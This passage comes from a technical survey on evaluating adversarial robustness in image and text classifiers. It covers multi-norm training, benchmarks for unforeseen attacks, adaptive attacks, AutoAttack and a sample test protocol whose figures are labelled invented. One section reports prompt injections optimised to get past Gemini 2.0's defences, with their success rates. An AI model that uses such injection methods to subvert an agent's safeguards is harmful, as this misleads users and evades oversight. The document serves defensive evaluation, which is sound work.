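The network trained on both limits did not score zero, but it was less robust to each attack than the network trained only on that attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the same drawback more generally. They ran every attack on each image and trained either on all the resulting examples or only on the one with the highest loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the highest-loss example usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained on a single attack.

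MNIST was again the extreme case. A network trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and per-pixel attacks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to mask its gradients against the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, even though it had trained on multi-step versions of both.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some kinds of robustness can be incompatible. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

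An attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 shifts this sum by 400, which is enough to reverse it, but can't flip the strong feature. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ limit of 2 can flip the strong feature but shifts the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on either the sum or the strong feature therefore resists one attack and fails against the other. No classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error rate of giving the same answer every time. Real images are much more complicated, so the proof shows only that such conflicts are possible.

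An attacker can also combine changes, for example by rotating an image slightly and adding a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh found that some combinations did more damage than either change at full strength. A model that passes a separate test for each change may still fail when the attacker splits the allowed amount of change between the two.

### Unfamiliar distortions

Many changes to an image don't fit any of these norms. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against five kinds of attack, including an elastic attack, which warps the image by moving pixels. Training on strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all four other kinds.

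One recommendation is to test the model against each kind of attack at a range of sizes, because a tester who uses only one size can make almost any attack look weak or strong. The smallest size should barely affect a network trained on that attack, and the largest should either substantially reduce that network's accuracy or start to confuse people.

A second study by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), turned this into a benchmark with six attacks that developers are meant to keep out of training: an $\ell_1$ attack, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, artificial fog, artificial snow and a textured noise pattern. The attacker optimises each distortion, for instance by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

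The benchmark score compares a network with specialists:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the tested network at size } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy of networks trained on this attack at size } k}$$

In the scores below, 50 means the network is about half as accurate under the attack as networks trained to resist it, not that it is 50% accurate.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, per-pixel attack | Score, $\ell_2$ attack | Average score, six unseen attacks |
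|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel cap of 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel cap of 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_2$ limit of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Cap of 8 and $\ell_2$ limit of 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training carries over to unseen attacks: every network trained this way beat the ordinary one on them by a wide margin. But raising the cap from 4 to 16 levels improved the score on the training attack by 17 points and lowered the average on unseen attacks by 5. A developer who tested only with the training attack would therefore pick the network that does worse on unseen ones. Liu, Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared architectures.

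Training on both norms took twice as much computation as $\ell_2$ training and added almost nothing. AugMix, which takes less computation and uses no adversarial examples, mixes random alterations of each training image. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's average score on the unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy, but that is less than half the score from $\ell_2$ training.

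These tests are somewhat lenient because the attacker had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If the defence rounds pixel values, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, the attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding weren't there. If the defence alters each image at random, the attacker can average the gradients over many random alterations.

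In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such methods on nine recently published defences. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two, PGD training and the cascade method of Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, were both forms of adversarial training.

Developers then began to report their own adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two other researchers broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Their attacks were often simpler than those the developers had used. They stress that the attacker's loss must be a reliable guide to success, because otherwise the search can keep improving the loss without getting closer to fooling the model.

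A classifier defended only by adversarial training has no extra component for an attack to work around. Testing it adaptively mostly means running attacks with more steps, several random starts and a different loss function, and including at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack packages these checks for image classifiers. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who introduced it in 2020, combined four attacks:

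- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the ordinary training loss.
- The same search with a different loss, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into another class.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and uses only the model's outputs.

An image counts as correct only if all four fail. The second attack helps when a network is so confident that the ordinary loss has almost no gradient. In its basic form, its loss is

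$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $y$ is the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the right class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5. The loss is −2/5, or −0.4. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer normally rounds to zero. The loss above is still −0.4, so the attack can carry on.

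Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower accuracy under this attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten points.

AutoAttack is a minimum standard. It follows a fixed recipe, so it can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find, especially in defences that add randomness or extra processing. It also tests only one norm and one perturbation size at a time, and it doesn't cover fog, warping or text. A model that does well on AutoAttack with a per-pixel cap may still fail against the second-order $\ell_2$ attack or artificial snow.

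### When old examples beat new ones

A fresh attack can fail because the search for it went badly. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.0 show how much this can matter. Shi and colleagues added eight defences to the model, one at a time, and compared injections built against the undefended model with new ones optimised against each defence. The table gives some results for the calendar scenario.

| Defence | Attack | Success, reused injections | Success, re-optimised injections |
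|---|---|---|---|
| Special markers throughout untrusted text | Actor-Critic | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Examples of injections in the prompt | TAP | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Filter that rejects improbable text | TAP | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Second model that compares the answer with the retrieved text | Actor-Critic | 68.2% | 5.0% |
| Second model that compares the answer with the retrieved text | TAP | 37.6% | 10.8% |
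| Second model that compares the answer with the retrieved text | Beam Search | 0.4% | 14.8% |

Before the attacker optimised against the markers, they looked fairly effective against Actor-Critic, but reused TAP injections already got past them 75.2% of the time. On the second model, testing with only fresh attacks would have shown a highest success rate of 14.8%, although an existing injection worked 68.2% of the time.

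Actor-Critic's scoring may be part of the problem. It scores an injection by how probable it makes the words of the harmful tool call, on average. If the later words are very probable, the average can be high even when the model is unlikely to begin the call. Shi and colleagues found that this score predicted success poorly. Luck may also contribute, since each search produces only a handful of successful injections.

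The eight defences were additions to Gemini 2.0 rather than adversarial training, but the same thing can happen with a retrained classifier. Some old FGSM digits fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' retrained MNIST network where a fresh FGSM attack failed. Old examples therefore belong in the test as extra attacks. High accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness, but any example that fools the model is a failure, provided its label is correct.

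### Do altered texts keep their label?

The usual check is to have people label a sample of altered texts without telling them the expected answer. Unaltered texts should be mixed in, because people disagree about ordinary reviews too. The difference in disagreement between the two sets of texts is the amount the attack caused, which was roughly 20 points in the study by Zang and colleagues. With only 100 altered texts and 70% agreement, the margin of error is about nine points either way.

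Invalid examples, in which the attack's edits change the right answer, make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose a fresh attack succeeds on 800 of 1,000 reviews, and raters find that 30% of those successes are invalid. The reported accuracy is 20%. Counting the 240 invalid cases as correct would raise it to 44%, but that may be too high, because the attack might have found a valid change for some of those reviews. The tester can narrow the range between 20% and 44% by rejecting invalid texts during the attack and letting it continue.

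Stored examples can instead make a model look more robust than it is. If 30% of the altered reviews really have switched between positive and negative, a perfect reader would match only 70% of the stored labels. A retrained model that matches 95% has learned from such examples to ignore words that change the meaning. A useful check is to test the model on small edits that *should* change the answer, such as "the plot never drags" to "the plot always drags". If accuracy on these edits falls after retraining, the model has become less sensitive to real changes in meaning.

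The share of successful attacks that are invalid probably rises as models improve, because valid attacks become harder to find while invalid ones still count as successes. Of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting network, 28% were invalid. The label check therefore needs to be repeated on attacks against the retrained model.

### A protocol for one classifier

For example, a developer might retrain a BERT film-review classifier on TextFooler examples. The tester compares this model with the original and with a control that had the same amount of retraining on ordinary reviews only. The control and the adversarially retrained model each need about five training runs with different seeds. The results below are invented averages.

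| Test | Original | Control | Adversarially retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Stored examples, built against the original with 1,000 queries each | 8% | 60% | 90% |
| Fresh TextFooler, 100 queries | 55% | 54% | 74% |
| Fresh TextFooler, 1,000 queries | 8% | 7% | 31% |
| Fresh TextFooler with restarts, 10,000 queries | 4% | 4% | 22% |
| Examples transferred from separate control models | 59% | 58% | 84% |
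| Same word swaps, different search, 10,000 queries | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| All word-swap attacks combined | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Misspellings, never used in training | 30% | 31% | 33% |

On stored examples, the retrained model scores 82 points higher than the original, but the control gains 52 points without being trained on any adversarial examples. Adversarial training can therefore account for at most 30 of the 82 points.

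**Rising budgets.** The retrained model's advantage over the control falls from 24 points with 1,000 queries to 18 with 10,000. Part of the gain is therefore delay, which may still be useful if real attackers can't make that many queries. Accuracy is also still falling at 10,000 queries, so the model's true robust accuracy is probably lower. If accuracy had levelled off, this would show only that TextFooler couldn't find any more successful attacks.

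**Transferred examples.** The model averages 84% accuracy on these examples, but which reviews it gets wrong matters more. If the fresh attacks failed on many of those reviews, the attacks are missing errors, possibly because of gradient masking or a poor search. Here, combining all the attacks lowers accuracy only two points below the strongest single attack, so the searches mostly succeed on the same reviews.

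Accuracy drops from 22% to 12% when the attack uses a different search method, even though the permitted swaps are the same, so some of the apparent robustness was specific to the way TextFooler searches.

The retrained model's two-point gain over the control on misspellings suggests that almost nothing from the retraining carried over to a different kind of change. The combined score excludes this result because the attacker has different limits.

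Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two points and raised accuracy under the combined attacks by eight. The developer has to decide whether the gain justifies the loss.

Training with several seeds shows whether those eight points could be luck. If adversarial training made no difference, the chance that all five retrained models would beat all five controls is 1 in 252. With three of each, the chance is 1 in 20, and with one of each, it is 1 in 2.

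A stricter control would be a model retrained on random synonym swaps, which worked better than stored adversarial examples in experiments by Hauser and colleagues. The tester can save computing time by running slow attacks only on reviews where faster ones fail. People should then check the labels of a sample of successful attacks on each kind of model.

### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, the March 2025 edition noted a lack of reliable benchmarks for judging defences and called for standardised methods. It also stated that a defence's effectiveness depends on how it handles both existing and unforeseen attacks. This supports including an unseen kind of attack in the test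 but leaves the choice to the tester.

NIST published a first draft of its successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and includes a new index of them. The abstract discusses mitigation methods in general terms and doesn't mention adversarial training or how to evaluate it.
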